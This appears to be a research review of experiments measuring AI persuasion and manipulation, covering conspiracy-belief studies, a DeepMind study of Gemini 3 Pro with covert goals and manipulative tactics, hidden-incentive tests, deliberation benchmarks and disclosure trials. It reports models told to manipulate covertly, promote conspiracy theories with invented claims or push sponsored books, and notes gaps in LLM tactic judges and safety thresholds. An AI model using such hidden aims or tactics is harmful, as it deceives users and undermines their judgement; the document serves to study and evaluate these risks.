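These experiments build on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief by about 20 percent. The study is a favourable case for AI persuasion because the model's statements, as well as its conclusions, were usually accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false.

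However, the journal issued an expression of concern about the study's data, as Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. According to a news release by Meagan Phelan for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 include 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the researchers still report a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. Their later experiments are more reassuring than the reanalysis because they found substantial reductions in belief among new participants.

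*Just the Facts* reports those experiments, in which Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what produced the effect. The first involved 1,290 people, all of whom rated their theory at 50 or above.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
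| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories about mistaken beliefs, and appeals to consider the people affected, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment even after an unrelated chat, so persuasion without facts may have lowered it by only 2 or 3 points.

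Two changes to the method made no clear difference either. In one, participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence for it. In the other, the statement they rated left out their evidence, so they could not lower their rating just by conceding that one of their reasons was wrong. Replacing the conversation with a single tailored message kept most of the effect.

The researchers could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points in the first experiment, which is more than half of the standard effect. Debate framing or an announced intention to persuade could therefore have had a smaller effect that they missed. The version without facts removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment cannot show which of them people needed.

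That people were told the AI's aim is relevant to accounts of manipulation as hidden influence. If the AI had succeeded only because people thought it was a neutral source, telling them its aim should have removed most of the effect, but belief still fell by 9.1 points. However, this finding is only about hiding the goal, and a persuader can announce its goal while hiding how it selects its evidence.

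*Just the Facts* and the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories together support the conclusion that people respond to specific, relevant claims that look like evidence, whether or not those claims are true. When GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories, it had good evidence to offer because most of the theories were false. The models that promoted such theories mixed invented claims with accurate but misleading ones, and participants found the mixture convincing too.

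### What the right answer leaves open

Checking final beliefs against the truth cannot identify manipulation by itself. Liu and colleagues called a conversation truthful if the assigned answer was right, whatever the persuader said. A persuader that invented a historical document to support the right answer would have earned the same score as one that explained the real evidence. Jones and colleagues give an example in which a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to persuade someone of the right answer, which improved that person's accuracy but not their understanding.

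An honest persuader can also lead someone to a false belief. The quiz's forecasting questions had no right answer yet when people discussed them, so the researchers gave persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks. "Truthful" persuaders had to argue that the trend would continue, but for 4 of the 18 questions it did not. On those questions, truthful persuaders followed the best available clue and steered people to the wrong answer, while "deceptive" persuaders, who argued against the trend, steered them to the right one. Compliance with truthful persuaders was higher than accuracy partly because Liu and colleagues scored compliance by the trend and accuracy by what happened.

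To separate error from deception, researchers need to know what the persuader had reason to believe and what it was trying to do. The people it tries to persuade are a poor source of this information. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students who talked with the consistently wrong model, which had instructions to deceive them, rated deliberate deception and honest error as about equally likely explanations, at 5.9 and 5.7 out of 7.

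#### From quiz questions to policy opinions

Some findings on checkable questions resemble those on policy. Claude beat human persuaders in the quiz, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI also moved policy opinions further than experts did. But people in a quiz have little reason to resist. Admitting a mistake about Darwin's ship won't hurt their standing with friends or colleagues, and a right answer might earn them £10. Liu and colleagues caution that this may have made persuasion easier than on questions tied to people's identities. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students moved 33 points on the questions they were least sure about, far more than people usually move on policy.

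Policy opinions also lack a right answer, because they depend on values as well as facts, but researchers could still score the factual part. For example, before and after a conversation about banning rental e-scooters, they could ask people whether they support a ban and how many injuries it would prevent. If support rises while the estimates become less accurate, the persuader has probably misled people. If the estimates become more accurate, the persuader may still have left out the ban's drawbacks or changed how much weight people give to an injury.

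A safeguard that works on conspiracy theories may be much less effective on questions with no known right answer. GPT-5.2 declined to promote most of the theories, presumably because it could recognise them as false. That reason doesn't apply to arguing for or against a scooter ban, and if instructed to be accurate, the model could still choose which facts to present.

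## Counting manipulative tactics as well as changed beliefs

Nobody can mark a final opinion on a scooter ban right or wrong, but researchers can examine how the persuader tried to influence it. In a March 2026 Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues separately measure what the persuader does in the conversation (the process) and what the person believes or does afterwards (the outcome).

In their view, manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to reason about a decision even when it fails to persuade them. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. For example, a chatbot that tries to shame someone into buying a useless supplement causes process harm even if the person closes the window, and causes outcome harm as well if they buy it.

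Developers can observe how a model behaves before its release, long before they can observe its effects on people's lives. Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts might also save money, because if the tactics reliably predicted changed beliefs, developers would not need to recruit thousands of participants.

### Nine experiments in three countries

The study had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. In each country, the researchers ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. The model was Gemini 3 Pro, which has since had successors, including Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026).

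In the policy experiments, participants considered a national question, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition or whether India should replace farm subsidies with cash. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

Everyone gave a first answer on a scale from 0 to 100, then met one of three conditions:

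- Under the tactics prompt, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Under the goal-only prompt, the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use tactics, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The control group read static cards that favoured one side.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then answered again and were given two tasks that tested whether they would act on their view. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser about using their strategy with their own savings, and stake an extra bonus on that strategy. In health, they could ask to see an adviser about their chosen supplement, and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups,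 funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

### How many people changed

The researchers counted people whose answers crossed a threshold instead of averaging stance shifts. If a person began on the persuader's side, or at exactly 50, the researchers counted the belief as strengthened when the person moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. If a person began on the other side, they counted the belief as reversed when the person crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a reversal, but a move from 10 to 45 does not count.

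| Outcome | Domain | Tactics prompt | Goal-only prompt | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Finance | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| | Health | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Belief reversed | Policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Policy | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| | Finance | 20% | 19% | 17% |
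| | Health | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Committed money | Policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| | Finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| | Health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, the model changed more beliefs and won more signatures than the cards did with either prompt, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. In finance, it changed more beliefs and led more people to stake their bonus with either prompt. The model did much worse in health. With the tactics prompt, it did better than the cards only at reversing beliefs, and with the goal-only prompt, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

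The petition results depend partly on the belief results. Each petition matched the participant's final view, and a signature counted only if the petition also matched the persuader's side. Assuming everyone who began on that side stayed there, about 77 percent of people ended on it after the tactics prompt and 69 percent after the cards. That difference would explain about four of the seven extra percentage points of signatures. The rest could be because people who agreed with the persuader had become more willing to act.

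#### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the results of a manipulation test in one country may not hold in another. But these comparisons pool the conditions, so they don't establish that the AI itself had a different effect in India. Participants there were more likely to sign, seek advice or commit money on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. They may have been more willing to take these steps after any message, including the cards.

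### Changed beliefs that may have done no harm

The outcome measure is called persuasive efficacy because honest argument could have produced some of the changes. A changed choice was also not necessarily a worse one. The persuader could favour either the stable fund or the risky one, and the stable fund may well suit a cautious saver. Both supplements also involved a real trade-off.

Even the money task had no clearly harmful answer. The researchers told British participants that a staked £1 would become £2 if their strategy did well, stay at £1 if it stagnated, and fall to 50p if it did badly. If doing well and doing badly are equally likely and stagnation never happens, the stake is worth £1.25 on average, so a persuader that encouraged people to take that bet may have helped them.

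A better test of outcome harm would include an option that is worse by any standard, such as a fund with the same holdings as another but higher fees. People who moved towards that fund would be worse off whatever their tolerance for risk.

### The cards behind the odds ratios

The study reports its main results as odds ratios relative to the cards. With the tactics prompt, the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. King, announcing the results for Google DeepMind, therefore described the AI as least effective at harmful manipulation on health topics.

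Yet the model strengthened the beliefs of 59 percent of eligible people in health and only 49 percent in finance. The odds ratio is higher in finance because the cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17 percent of people there, compared with 58 percent in health. Dividing the model's odds in each domain by the other domain's card odds lowers the finance ratio from 4.76 to 0.71 and raises the health ratio from 1.04 to 7.0. For reversed beliefs, the same swap changes the ratios from 3.44 and 1.42 to 2.2 and 2.3, nearly closing the gap between the domains.

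This exchange is only a calculation, because people could not use reviews of sleeping tablets to choose a fund. If many people changed their views after reading the cards, the cards may have been convincing, or people may not have held firm views on unfamiliar supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. An extra control group that read nothing persuasive would show how much the cards had changed people's views.

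The model was probably somewhat weaker on health topics. Participants given the tactics prompt rated its helpfulness at 3.2 out of 5 on health, compared with 4.1 on finance and 4.2 on policy. The researchers think safeguards on medical topics may have made it repeat its instructions and engage less with what people said.

### The eight tactics

The researchers used a language model to check every reply from the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics. The tactics came from a taxonomy that some of the same researchers had published in 2024. They had consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics about which tactics most threaten a person's ability to decide for themselves.

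| Tactic | What counts | Must it be false or unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | Yes |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or inventing one | Yes |
| Othering and maligning | Attributing bad qualities to an out-group, or unfairly blaming someone | Partly |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing limited time or supply | By name only |
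| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel they have done wrong, or would by not acting | No |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushing someone to follow a group's norms | No |
| Doubt in the environment | Questioning information from other people, institutions or the media | No |
| Doubt in perception | Questioning someone's view, abilities or memory | No |

At least one manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies under the tactics prompt and 8.8 percent under the goal-only prompt. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common tactics. A persuader with a side to argue therefore uses some of these tactics without being told to.

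#### Whether the tactics worked

On policy, the tactics prompt more than tripled the rate of tactics but did not significantly change any of the four outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more tactics does not necessarily make manipulation more successful, so counting them cannot replace testing the model on people.

The policy comparison does not rule out a modest benefit from the tactics. The data are compatible with a rate of reversed beliefs anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower to 10 points higher under the tactics prompt. The goal-only prompt also produced some tactics, so the comparison tests only the effect of using more of them. If tactics were spread evenly over five replies, at least one would appear in 84 percent of conversations with the tactics prompt and 37 percent of those with the goal-only prompt.

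Results from the other two domains suggest that the tactics prompt did help. Before rounding, it produced more change than the goal-only prompt on all 12 outcomes in the three domains. Three of these differences were statistically significant: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both strengthened and reversed beliefs in health. The 12 results are not independent, since each person contributed to several, but it would be surprising for all the differences to be in the same direction if the prompts were equally effective.

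The tactics may not explain that advantage. The judge read only the policy conversations, so nobody knows how often the model used tactics in finance or health. The goal-only prompt also told the model to avoid misinformation, which may have made it less persuasive. In health, people rated the model's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 under the goal-only prompt, compared with 3.3, so it may simply have been a worse conversation partner.

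The researchers also tested how each tactic related to belief change. Some tactics were associated with more change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. This does not show that frightening people backfires, because a model may resort to fear when someone is already resisting. To measure the effect of fear, researchers would need to assign it at random, for example by having the model add a frightening sentence to a randomly chosen half of its replies.

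### What the list misses and what it wrongly catches

The eight tactics cover an invented statistic only if it exaggerates a danger or promises a reward. A persuader could claim that a scooter ban cut traffic by 40 percent in a city that never banned scooters, and the judge would have no tactic to flag. Akbulut and colleagues include misrepresenting information in their definition of manipulation but do not count it. Persuaders given the information prompt from the 2025 levers experiments, which made them more convincing and less accurate, might score close to zero on this list.

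Selective argument is also missing from the tactics counted. Every condition in the study was one-sided, including the control, where each policy participant read six cards for one position and none for the other. The researchers presented those cards as summaries of opinions from top Google results, so participants had some reason to expect a fair sample. The odds ratios compare a one-sided chatbot with one-sided cards, so they don't measure the effect of one-sidedness.

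The largest omission from the count may be the model's covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as having transparent goals, and the model's goal was hidden under both prompts, so no conversation met that standard. Yet the judge flagged only 8.8 percent of goal-only replies. Participants do not seem to have noticed the hidden goal either. On policy, they gave the goal-only model an average of 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, and 3.6 for making it a priority to help them reach the best decision for themselves.

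Honest advice can also match the list of manipulative tactics. The entry for fear is not the worst problem, because its definition covers only exaggerated or invented dangers. An accurate warning about scooter injuries may rightly frighten a parent, and a judge that applies the definition properly will not count it as manipulation. But the judge has to know how dangerous scooters are, and it cannot learn that from the tone of the warning.

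The definition of an appeal to guilt has no such exception. Telling a rider that a scooter left across the pavement forces wheelchair users into the road may make the rider feel guilty, perhaps rightly. Telling someone that their favourite news site made up its figures counts as creating doubt in the environment, even if the claim is true. The judge flagged manipulative tactics in 1.9 percent of replies from simulated conversations where the model was helping a user decide without arguing for a side. Doubt in the environment made up a larger share of the tactics in those replies than it did when the model was persuading. Some of these replies may have been sensible warnings about unreliable sources.

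### Checking the AI judge

The researchers first tested the judge on clear examples that two to five outside experts had labelled. It was right 95 percent of the time. Of the replies it flagged for a tactic, 93 percent contained that tactic, and the judge flagged 94 percent of the replies that contained the tactic.

They then built a harder set, which left out the obvious negatives, by taking up to 100 replies per tactic that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions. The judge's labels matched theirs only 57 percent of the time, and 70 percent of its flags were correct by their standard.

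The laypeople's labels may have been wrong, so experts also labelled a small sample. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.05 between the experts and the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of the tactics than laypeople have. But 0.15 is close to chance, and better labels may not raise it much if experts disagree about what counts as an unfair appeal to guilt.

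The overall difference between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is probably real. The judge's flag rate in neutral simulated conversations was only 1.9 percent, including any false alarms, so it rarely mistakes ordinary advice for manipulation. It may err more often on persuasive text, though, and the counts for individual tactics are less reliable than the totals.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for people in this test. When a language model played the participant, the judge found tactics in 64.5 percent of replies with the tactics prompt and 22.3 percent with the goal-only prompt, more than twice the rates with real people. A developer who relied on simulations alone would overestimate how often real users encounter these tactics.

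### Asking whose interests the persuader serves

*The Hidden Puppet Master* introduces PUPPET, a taxonomy that separates whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. An influence is more manipulative the more it hides its aim, exploits weaknesses and targets the individual. Whether it is wrong depends on whether the hidden aim serves the user or someone else, and on how vulnerable the user is, how easily they can undo the decision, and how much power the persuader has over them.

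*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested this with 1,035 people in Britain and America, who each chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user depend on it, selling something or extracting personal data. In others it had a prosocial hidden incentive, and in the rest it had none. The researchers also varied whether they gave the model the person's profile, for six conditions in total. For example, the harmful version might offer to be the one place a lonely user turns to, while the prosocial version would offer support that left the user more independent.

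The prosocial version also had a hidden aim and cues to use manipulative tactics, so a tactic count could give both versions the same score. The incentive shows which version was working against the user. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, the goal was always covert and the researchers varied the tactics.

The results support the DeepMind finding that tactics are a poor guide to how much people's beliefs change. The researchers ran prompts from four existing detection methods on all the conversations. A general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5 had a correlation of 0.14 with the size of the belief change, and the other scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Asking a model to predict each person's final rating worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. Some of this accuracy may come from knowing the first rating, since someone who starts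 at 95 can hardly rise.

Unlike the correlations for the predictions, those for the detection methods use the size of the change regardless of its direction. A user who moves 20 points away from the model's assigned position counts the same as one who moves 20 points toward it. GPT-4o also did all the scoring for these methods, so its mistakes may have hidden a weak relationship.

On policy questions, the user's interest is often disputed. A scooter ban may help a blind pedestrian and inconvenience a commuter, and PUPPET acknowledges that what is good for society may be paternalistic towards an individual. The incentive is also a poor guide to the quality of the argument. A scooter company's chatbot might argue against the ban with complete and accurate evidence. A charity's chatbot might cite made-up accidents, even if it is intended to serve the user's welfare.

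Finding the incentive is also harder outside the laboratory. The researchers knew the incentive because they wrote it into the prompt. A regulator would need to see a company's instructions and training objectives to find it, but could count tactics from the transcripts alone.

### European law and the Gemini 3 Pro safety report

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A model could therefore use guilt and false urgency in a third of its replies without breaking the ban, if such harm was unlikely. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

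The researchers set a lower threshold because they could not ethically cause significant harm to participants. They also wanted to detect smaller harms, which can add up. If a chatbot persuades a million people to waste £5 each, the total loss is £5 million.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its capability threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and applied it in the Gemini 3 Pro safety report that November. In the report's test with 610 British participants, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when simply helping a user decide. The two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour, and Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

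The test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models. The report gives 421 participants for the persuasive condition and 189 for the cards. Even if 421 people had talked with each model, each belief measure would include only about half of them if the researchers divided people by their starting view, as in the larger study. A difference of up to about 10 percentage points could then be indistinguishable from chance.

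The decision was based mainly on outcomes, because the framework is concerned with severe harm from misuse. Google DeepMind said it would continue to monitor the increase in tactics, but did not count it towards the threshold. A later model that manipulated twice as often without changing more minds could pass in the same way. Because the outcome is an odds ratio, it also depends on the cards. A developer who wrote more convincing cards would get a lower score for the same model. Comparing one model with the next therefore requires using the same cards each time, and publishing the underlying percentages would let outsiders see whether the results had changed for the model or for the cards.

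## Comparing the shift with what an informed person would think

Another way to judge an AI's influence is to ask whether it moved people toward or away from their informed judgement, the view they would reach after a full and balanced hearing. Researchers can compare a final rating with that view even on a question without ground truth, such as a scooter ban. The result can differ from a check for manipulative tactics, because a conversation full of guilt and false urgency can still leave someone with a view that suits them, and a conversation can mislead someone without using any such tactics.

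### The distance left after persuasion

The simplest measure is the gap between where the person ended up and where balanced information would have put them:

distance left = |rating after − informed rating|

Suppose an AI moves a person's rating from 40 to 62. The stance shift is +22 regardless of the rating the person would give if they were informed, but the distance between 62 and that informed rating can vary widely.

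| Informed rating | Distance before | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 18 | 4 | 14 points closer, after overshooting by 4 |
| 51 | 11 | 11 | No closer |
| 35 | 5 | 27 | 22 points further away |

The person ends up closer to their informed rating only if that rating is above 51, the midpoint between 40 and 62. An AI that moves someone in the right direction still leaves them further from their informed rating than they started if it moves them more than twice as far as balanced information would have.

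Researchers cannot observe the informed rating of someone who has just heard one side, so they have to estimate it, either from a randomly chosen group that received balanced information or from similar people who already know the subject well. Errors in the estimate make the distance look larger on average, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap. If two groups have the same true average but the measured difference between them has a standard error of 2 points, the measured distance will average about 1.6 points instead of zero.

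### Deliberative polls and enlightened preferences

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider a question. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups with a moderator. The groups question experts who disagree with one another, and then everyone answers the survey again.

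Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* describes a Danish poll from 2000 on joining the euro. Support rose from 45 to 56 percent and opposition from 37 to 43 percent, so nearly everyone who had been undecided chose a side. At least a fifth of participants changed their minds more than once. For those people, the informed judgement the poll recorded depended partly on when the discussion stopped.

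A cheaper method uses ordinary surveys to estimate "enlightened preferences". Researchers compare well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise alike, and use the choices of the well-informed to estimate what the others would choose if they knew more. Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, describes applying this to American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Voters' actual choices fell about halfway between their estimated fully informed choices and a coin flip. Many of the errors cancelled out, but the popular vote still differed from the estimated fully informed result by an average of three percentage points. Incumbents generally did better than they would have with fully informed voters.

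The method assumes that knowledge is the only important difference left between the two groups, and its results depend on what kind of knowledge the survey measures. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid, affected people's political judgements in ways that general knowledge scores did not adequately capture. Bartels adds that people who are generally well informed about politics are often the most prone to partisan mistakes about how the country is doing. An AI that corrected such a mistake could move someone closer to the truth but further from the "enlightened" estimate.

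Even a perfect estimate of what people would choose might not show what is good for them. Althaus (2010), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, notes that scholars since Marx have tried and failed to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests.

### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls as the standard for judging AI's influence. It took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

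In the study, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals in one of 12 topics from 0 to 10 before and after chatting with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of them discussed their topic with the model for about ten minutes on average, and the control group discussed travel.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02), and there was no sign of it in the travel group. However, the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the other group, so a real association would have been harder to detect there.

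The six models did not differ significantly in how they changed people's views. The experiment had only about 43 people per model on each topic, so it could have missed moderate differences.

#### The spread of opinion

Deliberation had narrowed the spread of opinion, reducing the standard deviation of ratings by 0.13 points. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation grew by 0.10 to 0.11 points. This growth was not significantly greater than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so some of it may have come from answering the same questions twice. Deliberation had also reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged.

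Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. It is also unclear whether it is better for people's views to converge or move apart. People in a group may converge because they want one another's approval, a pressure that someone alone with a chatbot does not feel. Balanced information can also move people's views further apart if it helps them see which policy fits their own values.

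*Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of group deliberation, gives some evidence that people change their opinions after deliberation in response to reasons. The support that people voiced in discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinions later moved, especially when they justified their statements well. The study also suggests that standard measures of polarisation can miss how opinions reorganise.

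#### Why the result does not cover assigned positions

The models in *DeliberationBench* were not told to persuade. According to the paper's supplement, the only system instruction in the policy conversations was to keep the model's name and maker secret, and the suggested opening message asked the model to be a discussion partner. The result is therefore evidence about the models' ordinary influence. The comparison with deliberative polls has not yet been extended to a persuader with an assigned position.

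Assigning positions would also change what counts as a good result, because a large shift can leave people further from their informed judgement on average. Suppose balanced information would raise everyone's support for a proposal by 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and a persuader moves everyone 12 points toward whichever side it argues. People who hear the case for the proposal end up 7 points above their informed judgement, and those who hear the case against it end up 17 points below. The average distance is 12 points, compared with 5 at the start.

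Suppose a persuader moves people a distance p toward whichever side it argues, and balanced information would move them a distance d. If half the people hear each side, their average distance from the informed view ends up as p when p is larger than d, and d otherwise. They started at distance d, so a persuader that is equally strong on both sides never brings people closer on average, and it leaves them further away when p is larger than d, even if everything it tells them is true.

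A persuader can reduce the average distance only if it moves people further when arguing for the side that balanced information favours. For example, a persuader that moved people 6 points when arguing for the proposal and 1 point when arguing against it would reduce the average distance from 5 points to 3.5.

### Weaknesses of the standard

A group's average can match the informed average even when its members are far from their own informed judgements. Suppose a blind pedestrian and a commuter with no bus service both rate a scooter ban at 50. Balanced information would move the pedestrian to 70 and the commuter to 30. If an AI instead moves the pedestrian to 30 and the commuter to 70, the average is 50 either way, but each person is 40 points from their informed judgement. Han, Fishkin and Luskin note in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* that individual changes can also cancel out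 in deliberation.

A correlation across proposals doesn't show how far an AI's shifts are from those produced by deliberation. If deliberation raises support for three proposals by 2, 4 and 6 points and the AI raises it by 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is perfect, but the AI has pushed people 7 to 9 points too far on each proposal. A benchmark for persuaders would also need to report these distances.

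#### Who writes the briefing

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose what counts as balanced information. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) examined 65 survey statements on which participants in earlier deliberative polls had significantly changed their views. The changes tended to favour cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values. Because the researchers had only statements on which views had changed, they could not tell how often deliberation leaves opinions unchanged.

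The pattern could mean that the briefings or the discussions favour those values, or that accurate information does. Either explanation could account for the strongest shifts, which were on statements about facts. Gastil and colleagues quote suspicious critics on both sides. Richard Posner suspected advocates of deliberation of wanting particular policies, and Dean Baker used the phrase "propaganda exercise" for a series of budget forums that had a prominent conservative funder.

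Researchers could reduce the problem by asking people on opposing sides to approve the materials and having a separate team write a second set. If the two sets produced informed ratings 10 points apart, a persuader that left people 5 points from the standard would be within its uncertainty.

#### When informed people disagree

People who put different values on preventing an injury can read the same briefing on scooters and reach opposite conclusions. If one person's informed rating would be 90 and another's 26, the average is 58. Moving the second person up to 58 would put them at the average but 32 points above their informed rating. Researchers therefore need to estimate a separate informed rating for each person, based on their priorities and first answer. The estimate would still be wrong for anyone who weighs things in a way the questions did not capture.

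A persuader may also share an important fact that the briefing left out. Its listeners may then end up better informed than the people who deliberated, but the persuader will score worse on the distance measure. Old polls make this more likely, and Hewitt and colleagues excluded subjects such as immigration because the relevant information had changed. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time and advise developers against training models to match the benchmark.

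A lie can move someone to the same rating as the truth would, so a final rating close to informed judgement does not prove that the persuader was honest either.

### Whether the shift survives disclosure

Estimating what an informed person would think takes a lot of work. An easier test is to tell people what the persuader is trying to do and measure how much of its effect remains. If the influence depends on a hidden aim, telling people the aim should reduce it.

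In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this with 1,500 British adults in July 2026, just before a European rule began requiring chatbot makers to tell people they are talking to an AI. GPT-5.6 Terra argued for one of 60 policy positions, using the information prompt from the 2025 levers experiments.

| What participants saw | Average shift (points) |
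|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the AI's goal, assigned position and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98 percent of participants in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. Disclosing the aim and instructions cut the shift by about half. People who saw that disclosure also argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

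The disclosure told people several things, including that the AI had instructions to hide its aim. That detail may have put people off more than the aim itself. In experiments by Costello and colleagues on reducing conspiracy beliefs, a plainer notice that the AI would try to change people's minds did not detectably weaken the AI's effect.

#### What the lost half means

Disclosure reduced the shift by 6 points, but those points were not necessarily due to manipulation. A careful listener who learns that a speaker is presenting only one side should move less, but a warning can also lead people to dismiss good arguments. The distance measure can distinguish these cases. Participants started at about 50 on average, so they ended near 63 without disclosure and near 56 with it. If balanced information would have left them at 50, disclosure cut their distance from the informed view from about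 13 points to 6. If it would have taken them to 65, disclosure increased that distance from about 2 points to 9.

An influence can also survive disclosure without being good. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4 percent of people when a search page listed those books near the top, and by 61.2 percent when an AI had instructions to promote them. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books lowered the AI's rate only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

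The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so sponsorship gave no information about which book would suit a reader. The AI may still have described real attractions of the books it promoted, but it would have promoted others just as readily if they had been drawn instead.

Salvi and colleagues also tested disclosure after participants had chosen a book. Participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books the AI had promoted and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the AI had tried to persuade. This is weak evidence that the others were happy with the AI's influence, because they could not exchange their book for the one they would have chosen without that influence.

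### Whether people endorse the shift after hearing the other side

Researchers could also let people hear the opposing case, give them time to think, and then ask whether they stand by their new view and approve of how the AI influenced them. Because people weigh the values themselves, researchers do not have to decide which opinion is better.

Researchers have to wait until people have heard the other side before asking them about the shift. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people found the AI more collaborative when it had argued them into a theory than when it had argued them out of one. In the first experiment, those argued into a theory also came to trust AI more. But after a correction exposed the false claims, their belief in the theory fell below its starting level.

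A final rating may also depend on which side was heard last, which researchers can check by randomizing the order. If people finish at 48 after hearing the case for a ban and then the case against it, but at 62 after hearing them in the opposite order, at least some of those people have not reached a stable judgement.

The persuader may also have changed what people approve of. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the case of an AI that changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation. Researchers could ask people before the conversation which methods they would find acceptable and compare the transcript with their answers, though people may also change their standards for good reasons.

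Disapproval can be misleading too. Someone may reject a sound argument because they are embarrassed that a chatbot persuaded them, or because they dislike the company behind it.

### An experiment that combines the tests

One experiment could measure the distance from informed judgement, the effect of disclosure and later endorsement together:

1. Everyone rates a claim, such as that the city should ban rental scooters, and says how much they care about injuries, cheap travel and other considerations.
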